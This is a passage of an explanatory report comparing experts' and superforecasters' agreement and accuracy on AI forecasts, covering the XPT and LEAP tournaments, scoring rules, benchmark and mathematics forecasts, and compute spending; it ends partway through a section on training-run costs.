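# How far experts and superforecasters agree, and how accurate they are, on AI trends and AI events

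## Kinds of AI question, groups of forecasters and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means making numerical predictions about artificial intelligence, such as how well systems will perform, what they will cost and whether they will do serious harm. The predictions come from surveys, public prediction websites and tournaments that pay people for accuracy. Most comparisons are between domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts are specialists who forecast in their own field, which here is usually AI. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run questions about world politics and the economy.

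A common claim is that experts and superforecasters agree on near-term AI trends but disagree about catastrophe and policy. Ezra Karger made a version of this claim in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Karger is a research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods and runs tournaments. He said the groups differed on some measures of AI progress, but the real disagreement was over regulation and risk. Checking this claim requires first deciding what counts as a trend and what counts as a good forecast.

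### Trends, events and thresholds

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a contest about threats to humanity. The organisers asked participants to forecast the highest score an AI model would reach on MATH, a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models) of free-response problems from mathematics contests. They also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100.

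A trend-like question is about the future value of a quantity that people measure repeatedly and that has a past series to extend. The MATH score is one example. Developers had already published scores, so a forecaster could plot them, extend the line and then argue about whether its slope would change. Spending is another example. The organisers asked how much money would go on computing power in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists as question 46.

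An event-like question is about whether or when one particular thing, such as human extinction, will happen. Such events have few or no close precedents, so forecasters have to reason from arguments and loose analogies. According to Karger, the arguments in the XPT debates were about how long rapid progress would last, whether developers could make AI systems follow human values, and whether people would deploy risky systems anyway. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

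Threshold questions fall between trend questions and event questions. They are about when a measured quantity or a capability will pass a stated mark. For example, the organisers asked when an AI system would have written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers, and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school pupils. Forecasters can look at a trend in ability, but they must also guess where on that trend the mark lies, and sometimes whether anyone will try to reach it.

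The boundaries between these kinds of question are a matter of degree. The question of whether world output will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100 looks like a trend question, because economists have measured output for generations, but nothing in the modern series resembles a 15% jump. Karger described a similar gradation with lightning. Last year's deaths are a good guide to the chance that lightning kills someone this year, but a weaker guide to the chance fifty years from now, since technology may change the odds. No such record exists for extinction by AI, whereas the geological record gives a rough base rate (the frequency of an event in comparable past cases) for extinction by asteroid, a question of the same form.

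The outcomes of some event-like questions can also be predicted much further ahead than others. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) analysed 5-, 10- and 25-year judgments that geopolitical forecasters made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than generalists, but did no better on changes to national borders. On topics where expertise gave no advantage, accuracy fell faster over longer horizons. So the kind of question alone does not determine how hard it is or who will answer it better.

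The distinction between trend and event questions is easy to confuse with differences in answer format and time horizon. The date of the first general AI system is a numerical forecast, but it concerns a threshold rather than a trend. Time horizon also tends to vary with the kind of question. Most trend-like questions in the XPT resolve within a few years, while the best-known event-like ones run to 2100. When groups agree on benchmarks and disagree on extinction, the cause could therefore be the kind of question or the time horizon. The organisers also asked about extinction by 2030 and 2050, which allows at least a partial check.

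### Who the forecasters are

The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. It had 100 to 150 questions a year about world events, typically foreign elections, protests or the price of gold. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of forecasters, clearly won, and each year it moved its top 1% into an elite group of superforecasters, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). Some research suggests that superforecasters stay accurate on short-run questions. No one has yet tested them on questions that take decades to resolve, as *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* acknowledges.

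"Domain expert" is a looser label. To recruit experts for the XPT, the institute contacted university departments, company laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Analysts screened them by publications and work history and chose 80, of whom only 32 specialised in AI. Another 15 studied long-run risks in general, 12 specialised in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate.

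About 42% of the XPT's experts said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Karger called the experts a convenience sample and declined to present them as representative of experts in the US or anywhere else. A gap between the two groups' forecasts may partly reflect how many people in each group already worried about these risks.

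Large surveys recruit differently. Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts, a research group, starts from a list of computer science authors and asks them about AI, so the respondents, though self-selected, come from a known population. Respondents to large surveys usually spend less time on each answer. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers a survey that collected forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, some of them argued from how hard the problems seemed instead of extrapolating from past scores, so people may not extrapolate even when a trend-like question allows it.

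The last group is the self-selected users of Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast topics from scientific progress to geopolitics and can revise their forecasts at any time. Metaculus publishes two summaries of these forecasts. The Community Prediction is a time-weighted median. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with better records, then pushes the result towards the extremes because crowds tend to be too cautious. Metaculus users may include specialists and superforecasters, so they are not fully separate from either group.

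### How the XPT and LEAP work

Of the 169 people in the XPT, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverse these two numbers. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the breakdown of experts by field adds up to 80.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast independently. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and members could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. Finally, each team read the forecasts and arguments of other teams, and members could update once more. Participants gave written reasons throughout, totalling more than five million words by Karger's estimate.

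Everyone had to answer the core questions on catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. For numeric questions, participants gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions in total, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025, with the next outcomes due in 2030. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), which uses the forecasts to estimate future pandemic risk, counts 59. The totals probably differ because a question asked for several dates, such as spending by 2024, 2030 and 2050, can be counted as one question or as three.

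The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast better. They set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, when the shorter-run questions come due. The persuasion part also tested whether people who disagreed about extinction would move closer together if they had months to talk and a reason to convince each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

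Two weaknesses in the XPT's design limit what it can show about whether forecasts converged over time. First, experts dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters (51% against 19%, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Karger considered this a big problem for measuring changes of mind, but a small one for the final forecasts, because the people who stayed had hardly changed theirs. Second, the shorter-run questions had too few early forecasts to compare with the late ones. The XPT can therefore show how close the groups' forecasts on AI trends were at the end, but not whether discussion brought them there.

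The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and sends its panel a new wave of questions every month, with waves planned through 2028. The panel has over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, whose answers the institute reweights to match the national population. Because the same people keep taking part, the institute can track how their views change as AI does, and it can score the early forecasts while the panel is still running. Unlike the XPT, LEAP has no merged teams or four-month debate. Its expert group is several times the size of the XPT's and depends much less on the existential-risk community.

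### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

Forecasts of whether something will happen are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a model by June, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the company does and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for someone who knows nothing. Picking probabilities at random gives a worse average score of 0.33.

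Because errors are squared, forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 50% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The incentive to report honestly depends on forecasters caring about their average score. *Modeling Probability Forecasts* points out that a competition for rank can destroy this incentive, and the selection of superforecasters was such a competition. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% but needs to finish in the top 1% may do better by reporting 100%, which would give a perfect score of zero seven times in ten.

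Brier scores also depend on the questions. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will still average 0.25 on events with a true chance of 50%, but 0.09 on events with a true chance of 10%. A low average may therefore reflect skill or questions about unlikely events, so comparing scores on two sets of questions requires a baseline for each set.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to judge by their scores. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If it does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.01. That difference would vanish in any average over ordinary questions, even though the second person thought the disaster ten times as likely. Telling which estimate was better would take a long run of similar cases, and event-like questions by definition have few similar cases.

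### Scoring a forecast of a number

Forecasts of a benchmark score or a sum of money need a different measure, because the forecaster gives a spread of possible values. For every value on the scale, the spread implies a probability that the outcome will be at or below it. Each of these probabilities is a yes-or-no forecast with its own Brier score, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average of those scores. If F(x) is the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome at or below x, and the scale runs from 0 to 1, the CRPS is the integral from 0 to 1 of (F(x) − I(x))², where I(x) is 1 if the outcome was at or below x and 0 otherwise.

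The example below uses only four values. A forecaster expects a benchmark score of around 45 out of 100, and the table shows the result if the true score is 50 or 70.

| Score will be at or below | Forecaster's probability | Squared error if the score is 50 | Squared error if the score is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
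| Average | | 0.053 | 0.203 |

Nearly all the penalty in the last column comes from one line, the 80% chance that the score would stay at or below 60. A more confident forecaster, with probabilities of 0%, 5%, 95% and 100% on the same four lines, would get about 0.001 if the true score were 50, which is much better than the first forecaster's result, and 0.226 if it were 70, which is slightly worse.

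Metaculus treats CRPS and Brier scores as roughly comparable, since CRPS is an average of Brier scores. The two share a scale, but an uninformed forecast scores differently on each. A forecaster who spreads belief evenly over the whole range gets a CRPS of 0.083 if the outcome falls in the middle and 0.333 if it falls at either end. On the AI questions that Metaculus examined, this even spread averaged 0.172, compared with a Brier score of 0.25 for answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. A score of 0.2 would therefore be worse than an uninformed forecast if it were a CRPS on those questions, but better than one if it were a Brier score.

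### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

Forecasts for 2050 or 2100 can't yet be compared with outcomes, and a promise of ten dollars in 2100 wouldn't motivate forecasters. The XPT's organisers therefore turned to reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version, in which highly accurate forecasters are randomly divided into separate teams and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Forecasters then receive feedback within days.

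This method should produce honest estimates if the members of the other team are able and are trying to get the answer right, because a forecaster's best guess at their answer is then a best guess at the truth. The target group therefore has to be well chosen. Karger's counterexample was a random person in New York who is asked a complicated question. The best prediction of that person's answer may be 50%, whatever the evidence. The rules also have to stop teams from colluding or settling on an easy common answer.

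An experiment gives some support to reciprocal scoring. Karger and coauthors divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-run questions with checkable answers. One group earned nothing for its forecasts, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for matching superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. The experiment could measure accuracy because the questions resolved soon. Extending the result to 2100 assumes that superforecasters' forecasts are as good a proxy for the truth about extinction as they are for the answers to short-run questions. If superforecasters share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it. Karger and coauthors treat the method as a "silver standard", an imperfect proxy whose reliability has to be shown by its statistical results.

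In the XPT, participants gave three answers to each long-run risk question: their own belief, their prediction of what superforecasters would say, and their prediction of what experts would say. For example, someone might answer 3%, 1% and 5%. Only the two predictions carried a reward. The institute's published risk figures are mainly the unrewarded beliefs, so the headline disagreement about extinction is between answers that participants were not paid to get right.

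Predictions about other people's views are easy to misread as probabilities. In one LEAP question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then reworded after readers objected. An expert could be almost certain that about a quarter of the panel will choose a scenario, yet think the scenario itself much more or less likely than that.

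### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement can be measured as soon as the forecasts are in, but accuracy can't be measured until the outcome is known. Two groups can agree closely and still both be wrong. In the XPT, for example, the median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50, so the forecasts differed by $1 but even the closer one was $3 too low. On AI, both groups were too cautious, giving low odds to mathematics results that models later achieved.

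We should expect shared errors of this kind on trend-like questions, because both groups see the same published series and many people in both will extend it in much the same way. If the trend then speeds up or stalls, they will be wrong in the same direction. Taking a median does not correct a shared error, because it helps only when individual errors fall in different directions and cancel out. In the XPT, the groups also spent months reading each other's arguments, so their final forecasts are not independent. Their close agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between groups that had not exchanged arguments.

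How close two forecasts are can depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the XPT medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The difference is under three percentage points, which is smaller than many gaps on questions where people would say the groups agree, but the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is usually more informative for small probabilities, since a policymaker weighing the cost of prevention against the expected harm would reach very different answers from the two numbers. Medians also don't show how much the members of a group disagree, so two groups can have the same median even when forecasts within each vary widely.

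## Benchmark scores and mathematical milestones

Benchmark scores are the most trend-like quantities in AI forecasting, because developers publish new ones with almost every model. Outcomes are now available for the XPT's 2022 forecasts, a survey from the end of 2024, and *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025. The XPT's participants expected too little progress, while *AI 2027* predicted too much.

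### Mathematics and reading in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT's forecasts with outcomes on four measures of AI ability. Three were benchmarks. MATH is a set of contest math problems. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. QuALITY is a reading test with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.

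The fourth measure was the date of the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra points out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that none of them solved the sixth problem, which is typically the hardest. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
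|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the benchmarks, these numbers are best understood as the chance that models would score at least as high as they did. All are below 50%, so both groups' median forecasts were too low on the benchmarks and too late on the Olympiad.

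However, even a well-calibrated forecaster would not have put these chances near 100%. Over many questions, the chance such a forecaster gives to a result at least as high as the actual one averages 50%. By that standard, the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was a good forecast. Their 21.4% on MATH was an ordinary miss, since a well-calibrated forecaster would give a chance this low or lower about one time in five. The same would happen about one time in 14 for the superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU, and about one time in 43 for their 2.3% on the Olympiad.

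Four misses in the same direction look worse than any one of them. If the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see four surprises at least as large as the superforecasters' smallest, an outcome they gave a 20.1% chance, about once in 600 attempts. For the experts, who gave their least surprising outcome a 43.5% chance, the figure is about once in 28. But the outcomes were not independent, because the same general advance in language models contributed to all four. Each group probably made one mistake about the pace of progress that affected all four forecasts. Bad luck could explain much of the experts' mistake, but the superforecasters' larger one is harder to attribute to luck.

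The experts' average probability of rapid progress was two and a half times the superforecasters', but the groups could still have had fairly similar central forecasts for the trend. Part of the ratio comes from comparing the upper end of the forecasts, where a small difference between central forecasts produces a large ratio between probabilities. If both groups' expectations for MATH had followed bell curves of equal width, probabilities of 21.4% and 9.3% would put their medians only about half a standard deviation apart.

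### A survey about the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, invited people to forecast eleven outcomes for the end of 2025. Five were benchmark scores. The other six covered AI companies' revenue, public concern and the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models. Respondents gave a forecast for each benchmark and could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

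Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their outlook was closer to that of the XPT's experts than to that of its superforecasters, and they probably expected faster progress than either group.

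| Benchmark | Task | Best score when the survey opened | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as duplicating slides | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
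| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems with checkable answers | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The fourth column is there because OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a strong human solution, so a model can score above 1.

Epoch AI judged the median forecasts accurate on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. However, its OSWorld judgment used a result of 66.3%, which was later corrected to 72.6%. Against the corrected result, the forecast was almost 13 points too low.

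On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of 88% was only seven points too high, but it implied a gain of about 16 points over the 71.7% that o3 had already reached, and the actual gain was nine. On Cybench, respondents expected a gain of 27 points and models gained 47. A forecast of no change would have been far less accurate than the median on Cybench, but only slightly less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

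Respondents had sensible reasons for expecting higher scores on SWE-bench Verified. AI companies compete on it, its tasks suit reasoning models, and scores on many benchmarks climb quickly once they start to rise. But Epoch AI found that all the models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems. A single model would have needed to solve nearly every problem that any of them had solved to reach the median forecast.

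Besides neglecting past scores, respondents to the Cybench question relied on a guess about company behaviour. Many thought developers would hesitate to publish a high score on a hacking test because it would invite scrutiny, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose as well as the trend in scores. Anthropic did publish a high score, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 problems the company ran.

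The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and it matched the outcome of 40.7% partly by luck. According to Epoch AI, the median was around 30% below the outcome before o3's announcement and around 10% above it afterwards, so combining early and late answers brought it close to the result. The starting score was also doubtful. OpenAI's own test gave o3 24%, while Epoch AI's gave about 18.7%. Epoch AI's tests also determined the outcome, so some of the apparent slowdown after o3 came from comparing OpenAI's score with Epoch AI's.

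The respondents' ranges were more impressive than any single median, because respondents seem to have judged their uncertainty roughly right. About 80% of well-calibrated 80% ranges should contain the result. On the five benchmarks, the share that did averaged about 81%, and ran from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. However, only around a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

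### Why these forecasts came closer than the XPT's

The survey's respondents forecast about one year ahead, while the XPT's participants forecast up to three. When forecasters misjudge the pace of progress, their errors grow with time. If a forecaster expects a score to rise by ten points a year and it rises by twenty, the forecast will be ten points too low after one year and thirty after three. The difference in time horizon could therefore account for most of the difference in accuracy, even if both groups misjudged the pace equally.

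Later forecasters also had better information. The XPT ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants had seen only the early part of the rise. By the end of 2024, forecasters could look back on two years of rapid gains, and AI Digest gave them the current best scores. The change in FrontierMath forecasts after o3 is the most direct evidence that this mattered, because the survey and question were the same and the horizon was nearly the same. One new data point moved the median from well below the outcome to slightly above it.

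Differences between the respondents probably mattered less. In the XPT, the experts' higher probabilities suggest that people closer to the field were more inclined to expect rapid progress. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 also gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate. They scored −0.014 on average on the benchmark questions, against +0.059 for the others. The difference could easily be chance, given that the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. This is only a partial test, because few people in the survey expected progress as slow as the XPT's superforecasters did.

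The same forecasters' median for AI companies' revenue was only about half the true figure, so a short horizon and an enthusiastic crowd don't guarantee accuracy either. Benchmark scores are easier to forecast partly because most benchmarks have a maximum of 100%. Someone who starts from o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified can underestimate the result by at most about 28 points.

Across all 38 resolved XPT questions, including those on climate and weapons, individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. This suggests that forecasters should have a good reason to depart from the trend. But because the questions covered far more than benchmarks, the result doesn't show that extending the trend in past MATH scores would have predicted the later ones.

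Even strong forecasters found it hard to judge when to depart from it. Cotra finished third in the survey, yet overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's jump came about a week after the forecast. Epoch AI's reviewer, by contrast, forecast too high on FrontierMath. In May 2025 the reviewer expected scores well above 50% by the end of the year and considered 75% reasonable, partly because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But those levels describe difficulty for people, and models could guess some difficult answers by informal argument while still failing on problems that looked easier.

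### Where *AI 2027* expected too much

*AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI might progress from 2025 to the end of 2027, when, in the scenario, AI systems are automating AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The clearest overestimate was again on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. By the end of the year the best score was 80.9%, still below the mid-year prediction. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark, and most of them answered before the scenario was published, so the error seems to have been common among people who follow AI closely.

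The 65% figure depends on how the authors combine their predictions. They average by category, which gives results between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the authors consider less informative about AI progress. To their credit, they gave most prominence to the average that makes their forecast look worse. They also graded most of their qualitative predictions as on schedule, though such predictions are easier to grade generously.

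They also measured the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses to track progress in software work. METR times skilled people on software tasks and tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully 80% of the time. Progress on this measure ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model. It ran at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, because an error made that curve show much faster progress than that model implied.

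### LEAP's forecasts of FrontierMath and task length

In the first wave of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), in mid-2025, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). About 23% of experts thought the score would reach at least 90%, the level at which the institute regards the benchmark as exhausted. Across LEAP's early questions, superforecasters were close to the experts but expected slightly less progress.

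The forecasts cover FrontierMath's original three tiers of difficulty, but not the harder fourth tier that Epoch AI added later. The question will be settled by the scores Epoch AI reports. If Epoch AI changes the older problems, the institute will try to have models tested on the original set, and it can adjust the result if there is evidence that models were trained on the problems. These rules matter because the forecast runs five years, and benchmarks often change or fall out of use sooner than that.

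Panelists saw a current best score of 19%. By the end of 2025, about half a year later, the best score was 40.7%. Models had covered almost two-fifths of the distance to the experts' median forecast of 75% for 2030, and most of the distance to the public's forecast. Progress may slow as the remaining problems get harder, but it would have to slow considerably for the experts' median to be right. At the start of 2026, Cotra expected a score of around 80% by the end of that year.

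In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours for the best model. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the medians below.

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year a model reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
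| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and about nine-tenths of the experts' forecast. The forecasts looked only eight months ahead and concerned a quantity with a clear recent trend, so even short-range forecasts can miss a sudden jump.

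The two columns are also hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, more than two years before the experts' median date. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without checking that their answers agreed. Superforecasters were less inconsistent. On this question they expected faster progress than the experts did, unlike in the XPT.

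LEAP's reports on these waves contain forecasts and reasons but no accuracy scores. Comparisons with the latest results show which way the forecasts are likely to err, but not yet whether LEAP's experts or its superforecasters are more accurate.

### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

LEAP's hardest mathematical question is about the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. People had solved only one by the time of the survey. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The question is mainly about an event, though benchmark trends are relevant.

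Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, who responded between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts' median forecast was 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, and the other groups gave similar forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were almost identical for 2030, at 20.4% and 20.5%.

The experts agreed much less among themselves. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%.

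People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that his company was about a year and a half from solving one of the Millennium problems. They also pointed to the Olympiad result and to rising FrontierMath scores. Sceptics replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several thought that language models could not produce the new concepts a solution would need.

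The sceptics also had an argument unrelated to AI, based on the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* allow it to consider a solution only after the solution has been published in a recognised outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, treated these rules as decisive for 2027. He explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

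AI then solved two of the problems within fifteen months of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. An internal system proved that they can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the system found the proof about 88 hours after the company launched its first agents, and the group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents working at once. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, took another 17 hours.

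On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that the discovery came from working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and passed several independent checks. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he described it as unreadable.

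It is less clear whether LEAP's question has resolved than whether AI has solved the problems. Under the rules that Murphy and colleagues reproduce, the answer is no unless the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution by AI, or a solution by people who testify that AI substantially assisted them. If AI only assisted, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and probably could not have been made without AI.

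The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the Riemann proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the news a moment of enormous historic significance but said that people must also come to understand the proof rigorously, according to Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026). Formal verification alone does not satisfy the prize rules, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) also reports. LEAP's wording does not mention an award, so the Forecasting Research Institute might accept an earlier acknowledgement from Clay. If it waits for Clay's full process, neither 2026 solution can count before late 2028.

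The choice would determine whether the 2027 forecasts score well or badly. If the answer is no, the median expert's 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2% will get 0.0004, both excellent. If the answer is yes, the scores will be 0.81 and 0.96, among the worst possible. Neither result would be much evidence of how well these forecasters understood AI, because the scores would depend on the date of Clay's recognition.

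The forecasts for 2040 are better evidence because Clay's two-year wait matters much less over fifteen years. To meet that deadline, a solution would have to appear by the end of 2038. A 60% chance spread evenly over the roughly thirteen years from the survey until then is about 7% a year. The first solution came within a year. That alone doesn't prove 7% was wrong, but a second followed less than three months later, and many sceptics had argued that such systems could not do this work at all. The experts and superforecasters agreed closely, and both were probably too cautious, as they had been about the Olympiad three years earlier.

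Two Metaculus questions show how much forecasts can depend on wording. isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, asked about the next solution, whenever it comes, and in late 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance that it would come from AI. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof would have trouble meeting either condition, since Alpöge worked with Claude and a journal could not easily referee 17 million lines of code.

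## Compute, spending and revenue

AI spending has no upper limit, unlike most benchmark scores, so a forecast of it can be wrong by a factor of ten. Spending is also harder to observe. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, but outsiders may not learn roughly what a training run cost until a year or two later. Several forecasts went wrong because people started from outdated figures, even though these trends look easy to extrapolate.

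### The cost of the largest training run

In the XPT, the median superforecaster expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million worth of computing power. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected $60 million. This figure covers experts of every kind, because only five or six of the 14 to 21 experts who answered this and related questions specialised in AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the superforecasters' forecast and related ones with those Cotra made for a model of when AI might transform the economy.

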